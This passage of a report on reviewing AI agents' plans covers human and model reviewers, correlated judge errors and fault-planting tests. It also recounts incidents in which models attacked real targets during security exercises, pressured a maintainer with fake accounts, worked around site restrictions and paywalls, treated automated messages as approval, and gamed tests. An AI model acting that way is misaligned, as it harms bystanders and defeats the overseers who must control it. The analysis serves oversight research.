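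People don't always notice execution faults either. In a hospital study that Alexander summarises, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them.

The aviation study is most useful for explaining why controllers matter. A pilot who mishears an instruction can check every action against what he heard and find nothing wrong. The controller knows the actual instruction and so has an external standard to check against. A reviewer who reads only the agent's plan lacks such a standard, as the pilot does.

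Pilots detected 12 of the 24 errors they made while solving unfamiliar problems, but only 3 of the 29 they made by applying a familiar rule wrongly, though these numbers are small. Alexander suggests that people who use a well-established rule feel sure of it and don't look for contrary evidence. "Delete old files when the disk is full" is a rule of this kind, and the office manager is probably as sure of it as the agent's plan implies.

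### People reviewing an agent's plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people notice faults in a plan that an agent shows them before acting. They recruited 248 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the others had to accept it. In each group, about half could check and change each action as the agent carried out the plan. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

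The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and touring Japan were correct, and the other three were imperfect. The table gives the results for participants who could not edit the plans, with separate figures for those who could only watch the execution and those who could change it.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Distrusted the plan (watched only / could change actions) | Correct result when participants only watched |
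|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros, then sell dollars | Both transactions are in one step, and the agent performs only one action per step | 11% / 20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step looks up the full card number from its last five digits | 21% / 11% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | The last step matches none of the agent's available actions | 10% / 3% | 44% |

Between 3% and 21% of these participants distrusted an imperfect plan. These low rates suggest overconfidence, and the participants also distrusted correct plans just as often, at an average of 13% over the three tasks of each kind, so their approval didn't indicate whether a plan was sound.

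Some of that trust was reasonable, because the question was about the outcome and the agent often paid the bill correctly despite the gap in its plan. The currency plan is the clearest failure. It never worked unless somebody edited it, yet at least 80% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it. Even that fault was easy to miss, because the plan mentioned both transactions and looked complete to anyone who had forgotten the tutorial's point that the agent performs one action per step.

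Letting people edit the plans didn't help overall. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it. Editing raised the currency plan's rating from 2.0 to about 2.4, and the task then succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. But it lowered the ratings of all three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Success at setting the alarms fell from about 92% to 79%. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. One said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

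In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. Success rose from about 5% to 23% when people could check individual actions and intervene during execution.

These participants were crowd workers with no special knowledge of the tasks, no real money at stake, and a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Some of the faults were small. The participants had no list of questions to work through, and nobody asked them to write a standard first. A finance director reviewing a plan to delete the firm's contracts would know more and have more to lose. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a trained team would perform, but it is good evidence that showing people a plan and asking them to approve it can add almost no protection.

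### Models reviewing agents' work

An organisation with hundreds of plans a week will want models to review at least some of them. In the largest test of how well models find faults in agents' work, Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete recorded runs and asked for the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software repair, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal tasks, at 32.3%. The models often came close, with GPT-5.5 within three steps of the right answer in 49% of the faulty software runs.

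Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the judges were biased. Readers can calculate from the published figures how often each judge flagged faulty runs and how often it flagged sound ones.

| Judge | Software: faulty runs flagged | Software: sound runs flagged | Terminal: faulty runs flagged | Terminal: sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
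| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 had a detection rate of 98%, but it also flagged four out of five sound runs, so the detection rate alone makes it look more reliable than it is. Newer models are probably better, but anyone testing them should still report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the job, did better than these much larger ones. Rahman and colleagues trained it on 1,904 runs in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. Its training score was the share of correct steps it left alone multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. With an average of the two shares, Scout could have earned half marks by calling every step correct.

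Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large judges. On terminal tasks, picking the attempt that Scout rated highest from several at the same task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The gain on software repair was much smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

These runs were all finished, so the judges could see what happened after each action, including error messages. A reviewer of a proposed plan can't see that, but the plan may have only eight steps, while these runs averaged about 30, so it isn't obvious which job is harder.

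There is less evidence on plans that nobody has carried out yet, and it is mixed. GPT-5 almost never misjudged the plans in Ramani and colleagues' test, but those were for small puzzles with fully stated rules. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the older GPT-4o mislabelled most of the actions that agents proposed. Neither test resembles reviewing an office plan whose fault depends on a rule the model hasn't been given.

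A cheap general-purpose model may be unreliable at reviewing a strong planner's work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. They found errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4 marked the great majority of steps as correct, whichever model had written them. Scout shows that a small model can overcome this weakness, but that model needed thousands of labelled examples from similar work.

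### When planner and reviewer make the same mistakes

The simplest arrangement is to have the planner review its own plan in a new conversation. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each model was as a reviewer and how convincing its errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar bias towards wrong solutions from the same family of models, and finds that reviewers help more when their own solutions differ from the planner's.

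This is a reason to use a model from another company, but the benefit may be small. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

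Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem among models acting as judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better of two responses, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two of them would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. In fact, both were wrong in about 5% of cases, 7.7 times the expected rate. So when one judge was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time.

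Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.56, so three judges were worth about 1.4. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. The top models had few errors in common with small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but adding weak judges has a cost. A mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while the three top models managed 93.3%.

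The results from Hossain and colleagues and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* don't quite agree on the value of changing company. The tasks differ, and none of these studies used plans. The safest reading is that a different company doesn't reliably bring different errors, so an organisation should measure the overlap in errors on its own work.

Some shared errors may come from missing information rather than similar training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that they made errors in the same places. One possible explanation it gives is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions, though its data can't separate this from other causes. The seven-year rule for contracts is such a convention. All reviewers that don't know the rule will approve the deletion, even if different developers built them.

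That also explains how a model can usefully review its own work. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a reviewer with the same underlying model has some advantages over the planner because it can concentrate on one claim at a time, compare attempts that disagree, and look up evidence for a specific doubt. Blind spots remain when nobody examines a claim or when the available evidence can't settle it. For the shared drive, giving the reviewer the manager's standard and the finance director's answer would probably help more than switching to another company's model.

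### Measuring a reviewer with planted faults

An organisation can test its reviewers by starting with plans that experts have checked and that worked. Someone puts one fault into each of 40 plans, mixes them with 40 unaltered plans, and gives them all to the reviewers. Reviewers get credit for catching a fault only if they name it, since they might reject a faulty plan for the wrong reason.

Suppose a reviewer finds 26 of the 40 faults, or 65%. Forty is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. For the disk plan, this raises the value of a review from three hours to 3.9, with a range from 3.0 to 4.7. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 350 planted faults. Unlike a team of people, a model could review that many in an afternoon.

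The unaltered plans matter as much as the faulty ones. Suppose the same reviewer also rejects 10 of the 40 sound plans. If 5% of real plans are faulty, then in 1,000 plans the reviewer will catch about 32 of the 50 faulty ones and reject about 238 of the 950 sound ones. Only 12% of the rejections will be right, and the people who have to act on them may stop taking them seriously.

The redefined guide words offer a convenient way to create faults. Removing the step that asks the finance director which files to keep creates a "missing" fault. Moving the step that disconnects the archive disk ahead of the one that compares the copies creates an "out of sequence" fault. The organisation should then count the results for each kind separately. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 faults in the order of steps but only 8 of 20 missing steps also scores 65%, but needs help specifically with finding missing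 steps.

The mix of faults in the test set should resemble the faults that planners produce. Models' plans most often fail by breaking a constraint, so a set made up mostly of wrongly ordered steps would mainly measure how well reviewers catch a less common fault.

Even a good mixture will probably overstate how well the reviewer catches plan faults, because every planted fault is one that somebody thought of. If nobody preparing the test knows about the seven-year rule, nobody will plant a violation of it. A partial remedy is to keep every plan whose fault was discovered only after an agent had carried out the plan, and to give the original to reviewers who don't know what happened.

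Reviewers may also look harder during a test than they usually do, especially if half the plans they see are faulty. It is better to mix the planted plans into their normal work, perhaps one in every 20, after telling them that this will happen from time to time. The software must then block each planted plan from reaching the executor, whatever the reviewer decides.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

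Planted faults can be used to measure how well a reviewer catches faults, but not how many real faults remain in a particular plan. To estimate that number for a long and important plan, two people can review it separately and compare their lists. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing some of them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

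Suppose the office manager finds 12 faults in a long plan to reorganise all of the firm's files. A colleague finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The colleague found 6 of the manager's 12, or half. If the colleague finds half of all faults, then those 10 are half of the total, which must be about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 16 to about 25 faults in total, so between zero and about nine could remain.

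The calculation assumes that the colleague is no more likely to find the faults the manager found than the ones the manager missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the plan contains another 10 faults that depend on a tax rule neither person knows. The two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and 14 faults remain unseen.

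More generally, if the overlap between the lists is k times what chance would produce, the method's estimate is the true total divided by k. With 30 faults, chance would put 12 × 10 / 30 = 4 on both lists. The real overlap of 6 is 1.5 times that, so the method estimates 30 / 1.5 = 20 faults.

The estimate could be almost useless if the two reviewers are similar models. Suppose a plan has 100 faults and each reviewer finds 65. If they miss faults independently, about 12 escape both. If their misses correlate as strongly as the errors of the three top judges did, about 25 escape both. The reviewers then have 55 faults in common and have found 75 between them. The method estimates a total of 77, which implies that only 2 faults remain instead of 25.

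Planted faults can help correct this. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share, and the same approach should work here. Suppose two reviewers find 26 and 24 of the same 40 planted faults. By chance, they would have about 16 in common. If they have 20 in common, k is about 1.3, and an estimate of 20 real faults becomes 26. This correction is untested, and it can't account for a rule that neither the reviewers nor the person planting the faults knew about.

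Errors in comparing the lists can instead make the estimate too high. The manager might write "no backup of contracts" where the colleague writes "signed agreements can't be restored". Counting these as different faults shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. With 3 matches instead of 6, it would double to 40. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which compared safety analyses by different models. Matching items by their words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap.

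A person should match the reported faults by meaning and remove any that aren't real before estimating how many remain. After that, the larger worry is usually that reviewers miss the same faults, so the manager should treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to send the plan back, but an estimate of zero shouldn't persuade anyone to approve a plan that could destroy the only copy of something.

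## Plans that look sound but serve a different goal

When an organisation plants a fault in a plan to test its reviewers, it drops a step or swaps two and leaves the rest unchanged. A misaligned plan, which serves a goal other than its users' own, may have no missing or misplaced steps, because the planner chose the steps to reach that other goal and each can be a sensible way to do so. A reviewer who catches 65% of planted faults could catch far fewer misaligned plans.

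A planner can produce a misaligned plan in three ways. It may misunderstand the goal. It may pursue a measurable stand-in for it, such as the number of gigabytes freed. Or it may have learned to write plans that win approval, whether or not they work.

It's often impossible to tell from a plan's wording which of these happened. Step 2 of the shared-drive plan, which deletes everything that nobody has opened for three years, could come from any of them. The agent may have thought the office manager wanted a tidy drive, when the manager wanted staff to be able to save their work. Its developers may have scored it on how much space it freed, and deleting old files frees a lot at once. Or earlier managers may have approved short, familiar plans and sent back the ones that began with questions for the finance director.

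### What changes for the reviewer

A planner that has misunderstood the goal should write a better plan once someone corrects the misunderstanding. The reviewer's job is to find the false belief, and a quick way to start is by asking the planner what it thinks the goal is and comparing the answer with the external standard.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during security exercises. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. They told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, and attacked. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues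 that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

Claude Mythos 5 reacted differently. In its incident, it published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. In reruns, stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

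A reviewer can test whether a misunderstanding caused a flawed plan by supplying the missing fact, asking for a new plan, and checking whether the steps change. If only the explanation changes, misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause.

A planner that pursues a substitute for the real goal may not respond to facts about the real goal. Suppose 100 possible plans would satisfy the manager's written standard, and two of them do some harm that the standard doesn't mention. A planner with no preference among the 100 picks a harmful plan 2% of the time. If those two plans also free the most space, a planner that favours freeing space picks one of them every time under the same standard. The reviewer should find out what the planner's developers or software reward, and look most closely at choices where a higher score could leave the user worse off.

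Approval is also an awkward stand-in, because the reviewer supplies the score. Suppose that of every 1,000 plans, 900 are sound, 50 have an obvious fault that the reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 50 have a subtle fault that the reviewer catches 10% of the time. The reviewer approves every sound plan. The developers then train the planner until it produces each type of plan in the same proportion as the approved plans.

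| Per 1,000 plans | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 900 | 947 |
| Plans with an obvious fault | 50 | 5 |
| Plans with a subtle fault | 50 | 47 |
| Plans the reviewer rejects | 50 | 9 |
| Faulty plans the reviewer approves | 50 | 43 |

Rejections fall by about four-fifths, but the number of faulty plans that get through falls by only about a seventh, so the drop in rejections overstates the improvement. The reviewer's detection rate drops from 50% to 18%, although the reviewer works exactly as before. This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

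The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. An organisation that trains a planner on its reviewers' decisions should measure detection again after each round of training and follow up a sample of approved plans to see what happened when they were carried out. Correcting this kind of planner is also less informative, because when a reviewer objects, it may well change the steps to get the plan approved.

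### Where guide words stop working

HAZOP was designed with accidents in mind. Applying its guide words to the plan itself helps the reviewer find omitted steps and steps in the wrong order, but the reviewer still examines one step at a time. In a misaligned plan, the harm may come from how the steps combine.

Suppose Step 3 of a plan gives an outside scanning firm access to the archive folder, and Step 6 moves old personnel files into that folder. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they give the firm access to the staff's personal records. Bellay and colleagues call such combinations mosaic actions. In their example, the agent controlling an autonomous vehicle breaks a rule against targeting civilians by performing "look" and "shoot" as separate actions.

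Checking every combination of steps is impractical unless the plan is short. Eight steps make 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more. It is quicker to keep a running record of the state, as a plan validator does. If the reviewer writes down who can read which files after each step, the entry for Step 6 will show that the scanning firm can read the personnel files. This takes eight entries, but the reviewer must first think to record access.

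The other weakness is that the review takes the stated intention as given. A HAZOP team can believe the designer's account of what the plant is for. An agent's plan also comes with explanations, but reviewers can't rely on them in the same way because the agent's goal is in doubt.

### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The cases fall into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.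 Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An agent that sends an address through a link shortener to get around its fetch tool's limits has done what it set out to do, so its error is not a slip. The fault lies in its choice of means. A proxy goal would explain this well, if getting the data counted as success whether or not the agent respected the restriction.

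The cases are weaker evidence for reviewing plans in advance. A plan to download the figures from the agency's website would have been sound, and a reviewer would have approved it. If the agent then bypassed a paywall, that would be an execution fault. The reviewer could have helped only by asking what the agent would do if it were denied access. A collection of examples also cannot show how often models behave this way, or that Claude had any goal beyond the task.

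### An attack on a bystander

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests what new models can do, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

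Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later tried to find out why. When a long run fills a model's memory, software replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

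With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model chose the wrong plan and carried it out, so faulty execution doesn't explain this. Misunderstanding alone can't easily explain it either, because the model could give the right answer when asked.

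Sixteen facts that implied a prohibition had no visible effect, but adding the prohibition itself produced the drop from 25 runs to 3. The researchers didn't test the prohibition without the facts, so it might work less well alone, and with 25 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Standards should therefore state prohibitions as well as the facts behind them, so the manager should write "do not delete contracts" and also record that the firm keeps them for seven years. A list of forbidden targets can still leave gaps. On rare occasions a model inferred that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the list of exclusions didn't mention him. If a planner might pursue a substitute goal, it is safer to list what the agent may touch and forbid everything else.

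Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they don't know the details of Anthropic's training. In its findings on Mythos 5's earlier incident, Anthropic reported biased reasoning in some training runs, but this didn't become more frequent as training went on, which counts against a direct incentive. The company found no single root cause.

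The experiments also began partway through an attack in a simulated security exercise, so they can't show how often Mythos 5 would propose something similar in an office. And they include no example of a planner that has learned to win approval. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it assessed in September.

Evidence for such goals elsewhere is mixed. Anthropic has described cases where models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases.

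### Judging effects without the planner's reasons

The simplest response is to ignore the planner's explanations and look only at what the plan would do. The September assessment supports this well. Anthropic found in tests that monitors reading a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company had made much the same error in July, when it reported that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

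Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that he was probably an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers keep such files. Other justifications were circular, such as the argument that the exercise must have a solution and only this route was left, so the route must be intended. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could continue.

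A reviewer of the plan to free disk space could delete the explanations before reading it. Step 5 would then be only "delete the disk's snapshots", and it would be easier to notice that this step removes the only way to undo the changes. But the deleted explanation, that removing snapshots stops deleted files taking up space, was true, and a reviewer who never saw it might reject a step that the plan needs. The reviewer should therefore judge the effects before reading the reasons, and treat each reason as a factual claim that needs a source.

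Ignoring the planner's reasons altogether would waste evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the model's reasoning. A planner's remark that a step might hurt someone deserves attention, but reviewers still need to check any assurance that the step is harmless.

### What each step adds, and what other planners would do

Asking why each step is there works well on surplus steps, such as copying the firm's archive to an outside account during a clear-out.

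Checking whether each step contributes to the task works badly on harmful means. The fake accounts in the AISI incident did contribute to the model's task, because they made the maintainer more likely to accept code that might have opened a way to the protected data. A planner that pursues a stand-in for the user's goal will tend to write plans in which every step is useful. The reviewer of such a plan has to ask whether the user would accept each step if it were described to them plainly, however much it helps.

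Comparing plans from several planners is better at exposing unusual methods. If one agent proposes deleting files and two propose moving them, the manager knows which choice to question. But the result depends heavily on which planners are compared. In 100 simulated security scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. If one run of Mythos 5 made the attempt, a second would often have done the same, while a run of Opus 5 would nearly always have differed.

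Those low figures need some caution, because Anthropic's newer models also suspected more often that they were in a test of alignment. When the researchers gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the summary from the original incident, with the attack already in progress, both frequently continued it. The two experiments used different scenarios and counted attacks differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that hardly ever starts an attack may continue one that someone else started. An independent planner should therefore receive the request and the standard, but never the first planner's notes.

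Even the neutral-looking parts of those notes can mislead, because a reviewer who adopts the planner's wording has already accepted part of its argument. The original summary called real people "personas", and the researchers had to rewrite such wording before they could run a fair test.

If only one planner is available, the manager can ask it several times in fresh conversations. If the attempts are independent, five of them have a 99% chance of exposing a bad choice that the planner makes 60% of the time, but only a 34% chance of exposing one that it makes 8% of the time.

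### Separating planner, reviewer and executor

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a more thorough separation in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). Some models generate competing plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose among the results, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks. No component needs a long-term goal covering the whole project. Large organisations work in a similar way. Drexler offered this as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI, which he questioned, as a single agent that sets its own course and acts on it.

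Having one system plan and another execute helps a reviewer mainly because the planner has to spell out its steps. An agent that carries out its own plan can write "find a way in" as a step and settle the details later. If a different system will execute the plan, the planner has to specify the way in, and the reviewer can object to it.

Separate roles can help even when the same model fills them, but starting the reviewer without the earlier history matters more than calling it a reviewer. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. By contrast, the models that Järviniemi and colleagues questioned had the history in front of them and produced the invalid justifications. As the task went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely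 to call the maintainer simulated.

Separation fails if the planner can decide what counts as approval. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated exercises, the model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as authorisation. A named person or a separate system should record the decision in a place the planner can't write to.

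The open agency model also doesn't specify how the planners are trained. If ten competing planners all learned to maximise free space, each will propose a way to maximise it. Some work also doesn't divide neatly, because nobody can write the later steps until the earlier ones have produced results.

### Rewarding steps that a reviewer endorses in advance

Developers can try to prevent misaligned plans at the training stage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The signal for a step at time t includes all the rewards that follow:

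rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

If an odd early step leads to a high score at the end, training strengthens that step, even if nobody understands why it worked or would have wanted it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *MONA*, removed the later rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval aₜ, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later:

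rₜ + aₜ

In MONA, the overseer looks ahead, but the model learns nothing from how things turned out. In one experiment, a model wrote tests and then a program, and it earned a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the quality of the tests themselves, so making them easy brought no benefit.

MONA directly addresses proxies that take several steps to exploit, even when the overseer doesn't recognise the exploit. However, it also prevents the model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see, and it doesn't stop the model from exploiting the reward within a single step.

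More importantly for plan review, MONA makes the overseer's judgment part of the score. If the overseer catches 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones, training will remove the obvious faults and leave most of the subtle ones, as in the table above. MONA reduces the danger from a planner that games the final result, but it depends more on how good the approvals are. That may be a reasonable trade, because an overseer can spend an hour on a training example that an office manager would have to approve in two minutes.

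### Whether a reviewer needs to infer intent

Only some of these responses require a view about what the planner is trying to do. People who investigate such incidents disagree about how much the planner's goal matters.

One position is that reviewers should judge behaviour, not intent. Losing a contract is equally bad whether the agent misunderstood, tried to maximise a number or wanted to please. Intent is also very hard to establish. Anthropic read Mythos 5's reasoning, questioned the model, reran it from many points and examined its internal activity, which gave only weak evidence that its statements sometimes failed to match its internal state. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An office manager has no chance of doing better. Järviniemi and colleagues partly agree with this position, recommending that evaluators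 treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it thinks it is in a simulation. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also focused on something other than the models' motives. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes him as saying that the common failure in several recent incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

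The opposing argument is that reviewers can judge a plan by its effects only when they can predict them. When they can't, the planner's goal gives some indication of what will happen. A vague step such as "tidy the remaining folders" is tolerable from a planner that shares the manager's goal but dangerous from one that measures success by gigabytes freed. The remedy also depends on why the plan was flawed. Better instructions help if the planner misunderstood the goal, but a planner that pursues a proxy for the goal needs a different reward, and one that has learned to win approval needs checks on what its approved plans did. Recording only "plan rejected", without the cause, therefore doesn't help a reviewer judge the next plan.

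The disagreement is smaller for a single plan with limited effects. If the agent can only move files between two folders and the manager can move them back, the plan's effects are easy to predict and its aim hardly matters. The disagreement grows with the number of plans and how much each leaves undecided, because the manager then relies on how the planner makes choices that nobody will inspect.

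Even then, the reviewer can learn most of what is useful from the model's behaviour, without settling what its real goal is. The manager could ask for the shared-drive plan twice under the same restrictions, defining success first as 200 GB free and then as staff being able to save their work. Suppose the real obstacle is each person's storage limit, which the agent can look up. If it proposes the same deletions both times, it is probably planning for free space whatever the manager asks for, and its next plan deserves a closer review.

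## Keeping execution tied to the approved plan

By the time an agent carries out an approved plan, conditions may have changed. An agent that follows the plan rigidly will reproduce every fault in it that the reviewer missed, while one that adapts freely may do things nobody has reviewed.

The corrected archive plan for the shared drive is to copy the old files to an archive disk, compare each copy with its original, disconnect the disk, and delete the originals. If someone edits an old contract after the comparison, an agent that follows the plan rigidly will delete the only copy of the new version. An agent that is free to adapt might notice the edit and keep the file, as the office manager would want. But it might also decide that comparing 9,000 files takes too long and delete the originals without checking the copies.

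### When people depart from procedures

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two views of procedures. On the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. On the second, nobody writing a procedure can foresee every circumstance, so safety comes from people who judge well when and how to adapt it.

Dekker has plenty of evidence against the first view. Aircraft mechanics may lack the right tools or have only half an hour to prepare a plane with many defects, so they improvise. Their supervisors take the final signature as proof that the mechanics followed the procedure. Workers in a labour dispute can bring a workplace to a halt just by obeying every rule. In the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required.

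Adapting is risky too. In 1998 the pilots of a passenger aircraft near Halifax, Nova Scotia, smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, but the captain told him not to descend too fast and worked through the checklists. The aircraft became uncontrollable and all 229 people on board died. The crew couldn't tell how badly the fire had damaged the aircraft or whether an improvised landing would work, and Dekker doesn't claim that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them.

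He calls this a double bind, because people are blamed for inflexibility if they follow a procedure that fails and for disobedience if they adapt it and fail. Stricter enforcement makes this worse, since people then wait for stronger evidence before departing from the procedure, and they may not have time to wait. He recommends studying why practice differs from procedure and training people to adapt well, though he admits that nobody yet knew quite how to teach this.

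### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined whether operators need to do more in an emergency than follow the written steps. For their report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, they filmed crews from two plants in training simulators and analysed 38 cases, all with faults that the procedures didn't fully cover.

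In one scenario, the crews lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, then restored it by another route. Under the procedures, they then had to return to the reactor shutdown instructions, which included closing the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. One operator explained, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again."

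Another step required the crews to start safety injection, which pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor, if the pressure was below a limit. The pressure was below the limit for all seven crews that got this far, and they all skipped the step. Five were right to skip it, because their own cooling had caused most of the pressure drop. The other two had a leaking valve and needed the injection. Most crews sought a second opinion before skipping the step, but in one of the two crews with a leak, the shift supervisor had also said there was no leak.

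The crews knew why the valves were open, but they had to infer why the pressure was low. An agent's departure from the approved plan is much safer when it is based on something the agent can check directly than on a diagnosis.

The opposite failure occurred in a second scenario. A caution in the procedure said that crews might have to start the injection themselves "if conditions degrade", which gave them the authority to decide. Conditions did degrade, but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they believed they couldn't act until they reached an explicit limit.

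Knowing the purpose of the steps also helped crews catch their own errors. Three of 20 crews missed a branch and carried on in the wrong procedure. All three noticed two steps later, when the procedure called for an action they knew was wrong for the situation.

Roth and colleagues conclude that operators need to assess the situation for themselves, but they concede that following the procedures by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage, though the plant would have been in a worse state by then. Following an agent's one-off plan by rote is less likely to end safely, because such a plan, unlike nuclear procedures, usually isn't designed to provide that protection.

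### How closely agents follow a plan they receive

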